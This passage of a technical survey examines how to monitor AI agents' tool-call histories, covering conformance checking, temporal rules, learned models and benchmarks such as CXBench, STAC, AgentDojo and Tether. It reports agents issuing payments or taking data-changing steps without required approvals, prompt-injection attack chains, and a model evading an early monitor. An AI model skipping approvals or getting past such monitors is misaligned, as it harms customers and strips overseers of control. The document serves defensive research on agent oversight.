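The inserted token counts as *missing* and the leftover one as *remaining*. Their positions also show where the fault is, because p2 and p3 are the places on either side of the approval. According to *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020), the original version of the method included measures for individual places, so an analyst could see which parts of the model caused the most problems.

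Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, give the usual formula for fitness:

½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*),

where *m*, *c*, *r* and *p* are the numbers of missing, consumed, remaining and produced tokens. If the starting token counts as produced and the final one as consumed, this run has four of each, with one missing and one remaining, so its fitness is 0.75.

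The score depends partly on how the analyst draws the net. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding one *silent transition*, a step that moves tokens without leaving an event in the log, can change the score. A silent transition between `authenticate` and `read_record` would increase the produced and consumed tokens to five each and raise the fitness to 0.8, although the net would allow the same runs as before.

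### Alignments

An *alignment* matches the trace with the most similar complete run of the model. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, describe it as a series of three kinds of move:

- a *synchronous move*, where the trace and the model take the same step;
- a *log move*, which deletes an event that the model does not allow at that point;
- a *model move*, which inserts a step that the model requires and the trace lacks.

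With standard costs, each deletion or insertion costs 1 and each match costs nothing. The algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total. Suppose the agent reads the record, authenticates the customer, and issues the refund without approval. One of the cheapest alignments is:

| | Delete | Match | Insert | Insert | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | `read_record` | `authenticate` | – | – | `refund` |
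| Model | – | `authenticate` | `read_record` | `approval` | `refund` |
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cost is 3. To turn it into a fitness score, the analyst divides it by the cost of the worst alignment and subtracts the result from 1. The worst alignment deletes all three events of the trace and inserts all four steps of the model, at a cost of 7, so the fitness is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

Another alignment, also with a cost of 3, inserts `authenticate` at the start, matches `read_record`, and deletes the later `authenticate`. The first alignment treats the record look-up as too early, while the second treats the authentication as too late. An auditor who counts deviations by activity could therefore get different counts from two correct programs.

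Alignments can take a lot of computation. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for *safe* nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. It remains NP-complete for several simple classes of model with parallel branches. For a net like the refund agent's, where a single token moves from place to place, computing an alignment takes only polynomial time. For an unfinished run, a variant of the method leaves out the penalty for steps still to come.

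### Fitness and critical checkpoints

The table compares four departures from the refund model.

| Run | Token replay fitness | Alignment cost | Alignment fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `authenticate`, `read_record`, `refund` | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| `authenticate`, `read_record`, `refund`, `approval` | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 |
| `read_record`, `authenticate`, `refund` | 0.50 | 3 | 0.57 |
| `authenticate`, `read_record` three times, `approval`, `refund` | 0.71 | 2 | 0.80 |

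The first run pays out money without approval and has the highest alignment fitness of the four. The last run only reads the record more often than necessary, but it scores below the first under both methods. The methods also rank late and missing approvals differently. Alignment can't swap two events, so it corrects a late approval with a deletion and an insertion, which lowers fitness more than the single insertion needed for a missing approval.

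Longer procedures make a skipped checkpoint even less visible. If the model has 20 steps and the agent skips only the approval, the fitness is 1 − 1/39 ≈ 0.97. Averaging over many runs has a similar effect. If 50 of 1,000 runs skip the approval in the four-step model and the rest are perfect, the average fitness is 0.99, although the agent has issued 50 unapproved refunds.

*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (Anderson and Reza, 2026) reports the share of traces that conform fully, which would be 95% in this example. Anderson and Reza tested their method on a small web system with deliberate faults, and 81,088 of 100,000 requests conformed. They also counted the causes of failure separately: 6,985 missing operations, 7,445 forbidden ones and 5,982 that took too long. For an agent, a separate count of missing approvals would show the 50 refunds directly.

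Analysts can also assign different costs to different deviations. Rafiei and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters, and Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions with "milestones", which are steps that add a very large cost if omitted. If the cost of inserting a missing approval is 10 instead of 1, the run that skips the approval has a total cost of 10 out of a possible 16, and its fitness falls from 0.86 to 0.38.

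The higher cost doesn't work when the approval comes late. The algorithm can avoid it by deleting the refund, matching the approval, and inserting a new refund afterwards, for a total cost of 2. The worst-case cost has risen to 17, so the fitness of this run increases from 0.75 to 0.88. To prevent this, the analyst must also raise the cost of deleting a refund. If that cost is 10 too, the run scores 0.58. But higher costs also raise the worst case, so the two runs still score about 0.5 even if both costs are 1,000.

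*Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) combines a net with separate rules and assigns each rule a penalty for permanent violation. Only moves that advance the model can incur this penalty, so deleting the refund still avoids it.

A monitor for `¬refund W approval` avoids this problem because it checks events in the order they happened and cannot delete any. An organisation can therefore fail every run that breaks a critical rule, whatever its fitness, and use the alignment to find out what else went wrong. The monitor's verdict is final at the first violation, while an alignment continues to the end of the trace and can show several departures.

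### Closed models and open rule sets

The run with three record look-ups scores badly because the flowchart does not show repeated look-ups and therefore forbids them. Burattin and colleagues call such models *closed* and sets of DECLARE constraints *open*. A designer could add a loop for repeated look-ups, then a branch for emails and another for customers who change their minds. If the work varies a lot, the diagram becomes too complicated for a person to check.

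Anderson and Reza's method is also open, since it looks only for required and forbidden operations. In their test, this let it ignore the many operations that the recording software had added and the design did not mention.

An open rule set is usually better for an agent that varies its steps. Under the approval rule, the three look-ups are allowed and the unapproved refund is a violation, as an auditor would want. A closed model suits a short procedure where any unexpected step is a reason to stop, such as releasing software to customers or permanently deleting an account.

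If a developer adds a tool that changes where refunds are paid and nobody writes a rule about it, an open model lets the agent use it at any time. A closed list of permitted tools prevents this without fixing the order in which the agent uses them. The analyst can make a similar compromise in an alignment by setting the penalty for an extra look-up to zero and keeping the penalty for unknown calls high.

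### Grading the process apart from the outcome

Most benchmarks for agents check only the final result, such as whether the database contains the right refund. The compliant and violating runs of the refund agent would both pass this check. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent reaches the right result in the wrong way.

CXBench has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. A language model plays the customer. The requirements come from 53 "rule cards", each linking a legal obligation to the evidence a trace should contain. For example, a US bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give an address. CXBench checks that the agent does this before asking the customer to confirm the draft complaint.

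A program checks the final state of the business records, and a separate grader checks the process. Fixed rules cover the order of events, tool permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A language model judges requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. A run passes the process check only if it meets every requirement. Elkoussy and Perez instead use a compliance score equal to 1 minus the weighted share of broken rules.

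Yu and colleagues ran seven models on all the tasks, for a total of 840 runs.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 582 | 69.3% |
| Correct outcome and process | 116 | 13.8% |
| Correct outcome, failed process ("false-pass") | 466 | 55.5% |

Four in five runs with a correct outcome did not follow the required process. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.7% also followed the process. Checking the process also changes how the models compare. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of tasks, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

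Most of these failures were not about order, though 47 of the 466 false-passes broke one insurance rule about the sequence of steps. The fixed rules rejected 137 of the false-passes, and only the language-model judge rejected the other 329, so a monitor with only the fixed rules would have missed about 70% of them.

The results depend on the judge, which agreed with a human expert on 88.3% of 120 traces. The judge passed 33 of them and the expert passed 27, so the low pass rates do not seem to come from the judge being too strict. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same traces to improve the judge, so its accuracy on new traces may be lower.

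The choice of rules can also create a large difference between two systems. In the main experiment, the agent only drafts a request, and the control program submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. But some of the rules concerned how requests were submitted. Without those rules, the share was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

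### Models learned from agent runs

Someone has to write the model or rules before any of these comparisons can begin. Rehse and colleagues cite the lack of suitable models as one reason few organisations use conformance checking. Another process mining technique, *process discovery*, builds a model from the log.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a simple version for agents:

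1. Put all the traces into a tree, with one state for each distinct prefix.
2. Merge all the states that come directly after the same kind of event.
3. Remove every transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result is a finite-state machine whose state records only the latest event. On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs they had held back from training, the machines followed at least 99.7% of the events on average. They also rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled events on the eight datasets tested.

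Smaller changes were harder to detect. The machines rejected 77% to 100% of traces with one event replaced, inserted or swapped with its neighbour, but only 61% to 98% of those with one event deleted, as happens when an approval is skipped. Standard process-discovery tools often produced looser models, including "flower models", which are useless for monitoring order because they accept every sequence of known activities.

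A learned machine can even accept a violation that never occurred in the log. Suppose the log contains many runs of two kinds, both compliant:

- `authenticate`, `read_record`, `approval`, `refund`
- `authenticate`, `approval`, `read_record`, `refund`

The first shows that `read_record` can follow `authenticate`, and the second shows that `refund` can follow `read_record`. The machine therefore accepts `authenticate`, `read_record`, `refund` with no approval, because after `read_record` it no longer stores whether an approval came before.

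A machine with more memory would avoid this mistake, but it would still describe what agents usually do, which may differ from what the policy allows. If 300 of 1,000 runs skip the approval, the learned model includes that shortcut, and later runs that take it look normal. If one run takes an unusual but permitted route, such as getting approval from a second supervisor while the first is away, the third step of the method may remove that route from the model, and the next run to take it would look like a deviation.

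A learned model may indicate little about whether a run succeeded. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, successful and failed runs produced state machines with the same states and transitions. Across the labelled datasets, replay fitness predicted failure no better than chance. Measures that also used the frequency of each transition and other details of the run did much better. On the telecom tasks, they ranked a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one about 94% of the time. But failure here means the agent did not complete the task, and an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy.

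The order of calls in a log can also be accidental. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) tried to identify which tool calls in a set of travel-booking dialogues depended on the results of earlier ones. Methods based on which call came directly before another reached an F1 score of about 0.71, where 1 means finding every dependency and reporting no false ones. Tracing individual values from one call to the next worked much better. It found 94.3% of the real dependencies, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were correct.

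The values in the calls alone would not reveal the approval rule, though. A refund call may contain only an order number and an amount, both available before the supervisor agrees. The call could run without the approval, and only the policy requires the approval to come first.

El Yadouni and Li also turned recorded runs that requested money through the payment app Venmo into a fixed workflow. They left out one run at a time, built the workflow from the others and tested it on the one left out. Across these trials, the workflow passed 15 of the benchmark's 21 tests of the resulting state. In the trial that failed, the workflow needed a branch that none of the other runs had taken, so it handed the task over instead of acting.

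A learned model is still useful for finding routes to investigate. An analyst can search its graph for any path from the start to `refund` that avoids `approval`. In the example with two kinds of run, the search finds `authenticate`, `read_record`, `refund`. The analyst can check the log for runs that took this path. If no run took it, the path exists only because the method merged two different histories. If 300 runs took it, the violation is common, and comparing runs with the learned model would have missed it.

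## What single-action filters miss in recorded agent runs

A filter that judges each call alone must sometimes be wrong about a rule that depends on history, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Recorded runs can give a rough estimate if they contain violations that depend on earlier events. Many public recordings come from security research, so they often show agents under attack rather than agents that skip a step by mistake.

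*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 483 attack chains, each a series of tool calls that ends in harm. The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average against eight agents running on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. The rate was above 90% for seven agents and 77.8% for the eighth, whose model sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task.

These rates measure how often agents complete a harmful task, not how often a filter would miss it. Li and colleagues did not test monitors that read the whole sequence of actions. They required every step except the last to be harmless, so the last call may be harmful whatever came before it. Order clearly matters in some chains. One ends by deleting the only remaining copy of a document, which would have done no damage before the agent removed the original. But if a chain ends with a payment to a stranger, a filter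 might stop the payment without seeing the earlier actions.

On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried a single request with the same final goal and no earlier steps. The single request succeeded in 72.8% of them, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The earlier steps made the agents more compliant, but most of the harmful requests worked without them. STAC is therefore only partial evidence about violations that exist in the order of calls.

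### Five general rules, tested without a live agent

In their study of recorded runs, Kekatos and colleagues tested how many attacks a temporal monitor would flag. They converted existing recordings into traces and checked them with MonPoly. No agent ran during the test, so the results show when an alarm would have sounded but not how an agent would have reacted to it. The recordings came from three collections:

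- AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while it does banking, travel, office or Slack tasks;
- STAC;
- R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 are safe.

The monitor used five general rules. Each requires an approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rule for deletions is:

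`G ∀a. (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`

A program sorted calls into these types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name, and it recognised approvals the same way. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the entry. The program drops the search and the read, which leaves an approval followed by a deletion, so the monitor raises no alarm.

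| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o without defences | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The harmful AgentDojo runs are the successful attacks among 6,680 attempts. For STAC, the table counts alarms on the last call of the chain. Results for other models varied widely. Across the 22 sets of AgentDojo runs without defences, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks, with a benign firing rate of 16.7% to 34.8%.

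The rules fire on 29.3% of benign runs, so a company with 1,000 such runs a day would get about 293 false alarms daily. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

They also measured when the alarms came.

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| At the harmful call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
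| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

Early alarms in AgentDojo came a median of one call before the harmful one. They are rarer in STAC because the earlier calls have to be harmless, so few of them look risky. Seven STAC chains triggered an alarm on an earlier call but not on the last, which is why this table has seven more flagged chains than the previous table.

A gate that checks each call before it runs can prevent the harm even if the alarm comes only at the harmful call, but a monitor that reads the log afterwards needs an earlier warning. Some early warnings may be luck, though. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a hidden instruction then makes it pay the attacker too. The legitimate payment triggers the payment rule first, which counts as an early warning even though the monitor has detected nothing about the attack.

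### Why a list of risky tools would do as well

These results say little about the value of temporal logic, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user gives the task in a single message at the start and never gets a chance to approve a later action. `O approved(a)` is therefore false throughout every run, and the deletion rule reduces to:

`G ∀a. ¬destructive(a)`

On the AgentDojo runs, this rule amounts to a ban on deletions. The other four rules also become bans, so a single-action filter with the same word list would flag the same runs. Only six STAC chains and two R-Judge records contain an approval, so the approval condition can make little difference there either. The agreement between MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu on the STAC chains is good evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but not that the rules need a temporal monitor.

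The results for the four kinds of AgentDojo task show what the rules are responding to.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Payments are common in both attacks and ordinary banking, so the payment rule flags both. Travel tasks involve few payments or exports, and the monitor misses most attacks there. The rule about switching off protections never fired, because no AgentDojo tool switches them off.

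In the first version of the test, history affected the verdicts only by mistake. The list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". A call to `invite_user_to_slack` therefore counted as an approval and stopped all five rules from firing for the rest of the run. This mistake affected 595 calls, and fixing it raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The test also misclassified some look-ups of past transactions as payments. Correcting both mistakes raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

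Other reasonable ways of classifying the tools also change the results. Kekatos and colleagues classified 54 tools by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs on 47. When they tried alternative classifications, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the benign firing rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. Both rates were highest with the hand-corrected version.

Most of the unsafe cases in R-Judge involve what the agent wrote or disclosed, such as misinformation, dangerous advice or private details. Better records of approvals would not help detect these cases, because a run in which the agent gives dangerous advice can have the same sequence of tool calls as one in which it gives good advice. About 29% of the STAC cases also depend on content, and the monitor can flag them only if the agent delivers the text through a risky type of call.

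Some R-Judge cases suit a rule about order. In one, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without asking the owner. None of the five rules covers this, but MonPoly flags it under a rule that requires consent before any permanent grant of access. MonPoly raises no alarm if the trace contains an earlier consent.

Even a well-chosen temporal rule may have to be combined with other checks. In the simulated missions of the medical-evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues found that a substantial share of attacks still succeeded when the monitor used only one or two of three kinds of rules: temporal rules, rules about location, and rules about text.

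### Requiring a known payee

One result in the study of recorded runs does depend on history. Kekatos and colleagues used GPT-4o's banking runs to compare the general payment rule with the payee rule described earlier, which allows transfers only to payees listed in earlier account data. They made a similar comparison for office tasks, where the stricter rule required an email's recipient to have already appeared in a structured field of a tool result, such as a contact or a meeting participant.

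| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without approval | 456 of 576 (79.2%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 1.80 |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 2.92 |
| Data sent out without approval | 220 of 518 (42.5%) | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 2.79 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 203 of 518 (39.2%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 3.61 |

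The benign firing rate for banking is lower here than in the previous table because each row tests one rule instead of all five.

A single-action filter cannot apply the payee rule, because the transfer call doesn't show where the account number came from. The rule also passes the shuffling test for rules about order, because the run becomes a violation if the agent looks up the supplier only after paying. However, an attacker who can plant a line that looks like account data can make this version of the rule accept the wrong payee.

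The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of harmless runs flagged. It is 79.2 / 44.0 = 1.80 for the general payment rule and 70.0 / 24.0 = 2.92 for the payee rule. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is an attack by this ratio.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 banking runs are successful attacks. The general rule would flag 79 of them and 4,356 harmless runs, so 1.8% of its alarms would be real. The payee rule would flag 70 attacks and 2,376 harmless runs, so 2.9% of its alarms would be real. With the payee rule, reviewers would have 1,980 fewer false alarms to check, but the rule would miss nine more attacks. It would be a useful improvement, although nearly all its alarms would still be false.

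These estimates rest on very few harmless runs. The payee rule cleared five of the 25 banking runs that the general rule was tested on, and the email rule cleared two of the 46 office runs. The 95% interval for the payee rule's benign firing rate is 11.5% to 43.4%, which overlaps the interval for the general rule.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled the harmless runs from all the models and used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the runs where two rules give different verdicts. The banking result for GPT-4o alone is inconclusive, because five differences in the same direction have a two-sided *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06 if each rule is equally likely to be the one that raised the alarm. In the pooled data, the payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 banking runs (*p* = 5.3 × 10⁻²³), and the email rule removed alarms from 37 of 1,376 office runs (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹). Neither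 rule added any alarms.

The tiny *p*-values overstate the evidence. On these runs, each stricter rule can only remove alarms that the general rule raised, so no run could have counted against the stricter rule. The pooled runs are also not independent, because the 700 banking runs come from 28 sets of about 25 runs, and the sets largely repeat the same tasks.

Removing 75 alarms from 700 runs lowers the benign firing rate by 10.7 percentage points, about half the reduction for GPT-4o. Among the 22 sets of runs without defences, the payee rule lowered the rate in 20 and left it unchanged in two. The median reduction was 8 points, so GPT-4o is a favourable example.

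The improvement would be even smaller for an organisation that kept the other three general rules. Using both stricter rules in the full set lowered the benign firing rate across all four kinds of task from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. Many harmless runs still triggered one of the unchanged rules.

### Direct comparisons

A fairer test of single-action filters would include pairs of runs that end in the same call, where only the history determines whether the call is allowed. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 such pairs for office and business agents. In one pair, the agent publishes a product update in both runs but has the required approval only in the harmless run, not the risky one.

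A language model checked either the final action alone or the action with its history and background information. GPT-4o-mini found 9% of the violations without the history and background information and 96% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12% to 97%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7% to 89%. With the added information, GPT-4o-mini also accepted 94% of the harmless runs, so its high detection rate did not come from flagging everything.

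The low scores without history follow from the design, because a check that sees only the action cannot tell the two runs in a pair apart. The high scores with history are more informative, because they show that the facts missing from the action-only check were enough to judge most cases. But the check with history also received material such as approval records and destination details, so the difference in scores does not come from past actions alone.

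Cong and colleagues also excluded cases where reordering events would change the verdict but not the relevant facts. The benchmark therefore tests the effects of earlier events, such as whether an approval is in place, rather than order itself. It covers required checkpoints but not rules that forbid a particular sequence regardless of the state it produces.

They ran several existing types of guardrail on the same cases.

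| Guardrail | History-dependent violations missed |
|---|---|
| Rules for each step | 100% |
| Rules that read earlier steps | 92% |
| Language model that judges the current action | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the run | 39% |

Even the rules that read earlier steps missed 92% of violations, because they did not work out the facts the policy depended on, such as who would receive a file or whether anyone had approved an update. The payee rule does work out one such fact, by extracting known account numbers from earlier results.

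Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of recorded runs from a company's marketing agent. The share of cases in which they found violations was 49 percentage points higher when they checked the history as well as the final action. In one case, the agent was about to copy an email campaign to an outside marketing platform. The copying was routine, but the draft contained internal prices from an earlier step.

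A single-action filter can also miss a violation that depends on what the agent has already put in a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor after copying confidential invoice rows into it. Sending the report before adding the rows would have been fine. The paper's monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test that also included cases visible from the call alone.

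Sankar and colleagues studied ordinary customer-service tasks, where nobody was attacking the agent. Without a guard, five Qwen models made 187 calls that came too early under LeanGuard's rules, for example before the agent had identified the customer. Most of these calls failed or changed nothing, but 17 succeeded and changed the system's data, about one in every 82 runs. These 17 were about half of the 33 data-changing calls that broke any rule. The true numbers may be higher, because the replay could not check whether customers had given consent.

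LeanGuard was then compared with two other guards. Progent applies a set of permissions to each call, and ToolSafe checks individual calls and gives the agent feedback.

| Guard | Runs with a violation that changed data | Violating calls | Calls that came too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 1,390 (2.0%) | 33 | 17 |
| ToolSafe | 22 of 1,390 (1.6%) | 28 | 14 |
| Progent | 36 of 1,390 (2.6%) | 41 | 23 |
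| LeanGuard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither ToolSafe nor Progent changed the violation rate significantly. LeanGuard's violation rates of zero follow from its design, since the test defines violations by LeanGuard's own rules. The results for the other guards are therefore more useful. With Progent in place, more than half of the remaining violations were calls made too early, the kind of error that single-call permissions are least able to prevent.

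The Qwen models in this comparison are small, at 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger models may skip fewer steps. *VIGIL* (2026) uses recordings from a more capable agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also compares its monitor with Progent. None of these comparisons covers the leading models of late 2026. No public test appears to measure both a single-action filter and a sequence monitor on recorded runs from a current model, with each compliant run paired with a violating run that has the same calls in a different order.

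## Recording a history that the monitor can trust

A monitor for the refund rule needs a `refund` event whenever the agent pays money back, and an `approval` event only when a supervisor has agreed. The software that runs the agent records tool names, arguments, results and messages, so someone has to decide which of these count as each event.

### From tool calls to events

The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested depend on a program that labels tools by the words in their names. When they checked it against 54 hand-labelled tools, 27 of the 30 labels it assigned for risky types were correct (a precision of 0.90). It assigned 27 of the 32 labels it should have (a recall of 0.84).

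The table shows how the detection results change with the labels.

| Labels | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo harmless runs flagged | STAC chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the program | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| From the program, without tools that match several types | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

An attack is 2.4 times as likely as a harmless run to raise an alarm with the program's labels, but only 1.8 times as likely with the corrected labels. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so every use of a tool that the corrections add to a risky type raises an alarm. Better labels should help more when the trace contains the approvals.

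The precision and recall figures cover the risky types but not approvals, where a mistake can do more damage. If the program fails to recognise a risky tool, the monitor misses that tool's calls. If it mistakes another call for an approval, the rules don't fire for the rest of the run, as happened with the tools that had "Slack" in their names. The first version also counted `list_authorized_personnel`, which only looks up names, as an approval.

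Converting calls to events also loses information. The general rules ignore arguments, and a call that matches no type produces no event. In 136 of the 483 STAC chains, the monitor cannot flag the last call because it falls outside the five types, for example when it edits a spam rule or a calendar entry. Dropping harmless look-ups does not affect a rule that only requires an earlier approval, but it can change the verdict of a rule about the next event, because two calls that had a look-up between them become adjacent.

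According to InfoQ, the AWS policy language Dogwood generates one action for each tool in the list that the agent's tool server publishes. The policy author refers to those actions directly, so they don't have to be inferred from names. This works well if each tool does one thing.

### Shell commands

Coding agents often have a shell, a single tool that runs any command, so the tool name doesn't show whether the agent listed a folder or uploaded a customer database. Reading the command may not help either, because it can start a script whose effects are hard to predict from the text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks what a command does to files and the network.

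In their example, an agent may read a confidential inventory and may upload a status report to an outside site, but it must not upload the inventory. It runs three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, site)` | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | Public | Allow |
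| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, site)` | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical. The copy has changed the report's label to "Sensitive", so the policy forbids the second upload.

Tether handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
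2. A tracer records the *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.
3. Tether translates these into a sequence of abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. There are eleven kinds.
4. A monitor written in Lean 4 checks the actions against the policy and the current labels. If it allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

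The labels summarise the history, as the states of a finite-state machine do. A copied file inherits the source's label, so the upload would still fail if the agent first moved the inventory through five temporary files. A rule over a plain list of past events would have to trace each copy. Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context. Reading a sensitive file raises that label, and anything the agent then writes inherits it.

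System calls do not show which bytes a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This avoids missing real transfers but causes false alarms. For example, when an agent searches every file on the machine for a word, the search opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks later actions.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their test policy, including that data labelled "Secret" never enters the agent's context. The proofs hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length, but they don't cover the translation from system calls to those actions, where the bugs turned up. When a second model tried to get around an early version, it succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the tracer did not handle files with more than one name. After two rounds of repairs, the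 rate was zero.

In the main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks but also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The test favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which leaves out background processes and database queries. The researchers also refined the policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs, so the rates could be worse on new tasks. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content that Tether cannot make, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious.

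Even a complete log of system calls can lack evidence that appears in the agent's own log, and the agent's log can lack evidence that appears in the system calls. King, Zhang and colleagues recorded both logs for 4,047 agent sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). A tampered tool can read a password file and send it away while returning the expected answer, so the agent's log contains only a routine call. A misleading tool description can change what the agent decides without causing any unusual system call. Detectors that used both logs generally did better than detectors that used only one. But the test counted an attack as successful only if it left a recognisable sign in at least one log, so the results don't measure how many attacks would leave no such sign in either.

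When many agents run on one machine, the software also has to match each system call to the right session. King and colleagues gave every session its own container and tracer. In a check with 30 sessions, none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong log. The method does not cover agents that were already running when the tracer started, or agents built into desktop applications. It also assumes that the agent does not tamper with the tracer.

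### What benchmarks record

Researchers can test a sequence rule on recorded runs only if the recordings contain the events it needs. Kekatos and colleagues audited the three collections from their study.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
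| Time of each event | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a better parser would not find any. In all 6,899 runs, the user's only message comes before the agent has proposed anything, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools lets the agent ask for approval.

STAC has 2.6 user messages per run on average, so users could approve actions in those messages. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the messages instead of the tool names, they found wording that grants permission in 39 of the 483 chains. The wording came before the harmful step in only three of them, and approval given after that step cannot justify it.

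To find out whether approvals are simply hard to record, they ran the same search on 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and the runs average 7.1 user messages. τ-bench has no approval tool either, but in 1,039 runs (52.5%) the user gave permission before the change. Each time, the user was answering a message in which the agent had made no tool call.

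Since 88.7% of the runs contain a change, permission came first in about 59% of those that needed it. In the remaining runs, the agent may have broken the policy, or the user may have agreed in words that the search did not recognise. A match also doesn't prove that the user agreed to that particular change. Still, the contrast with STAC's 0.6% is large, and it holds for both the airline and retail tasks and both models that produced the runs. Adding an approval column to AgentDojo's log would not help unless the benchmark also gave the user a later turn.

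τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how many a monitor would detect. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

### Twelve fields

They also propose twelve fields for every event. They list only the names, so the examples below, for an $80 refund, show one possible reading of them.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:05:09 |
| `actor` | The refund agent |
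| `tool` | `refund` |
| `action` | Payment |
| `object` | Order 17 |
| `recipient` | The customer's card |
| `source` | The look-up that returned the card |
| `approval_id` | The number of the supervisor's approval |
| `session_id` | This customer's conversation |
| `state_before` | Paid |
| `state_after` | Refunded |
| `trust_domain` | The company's order system |

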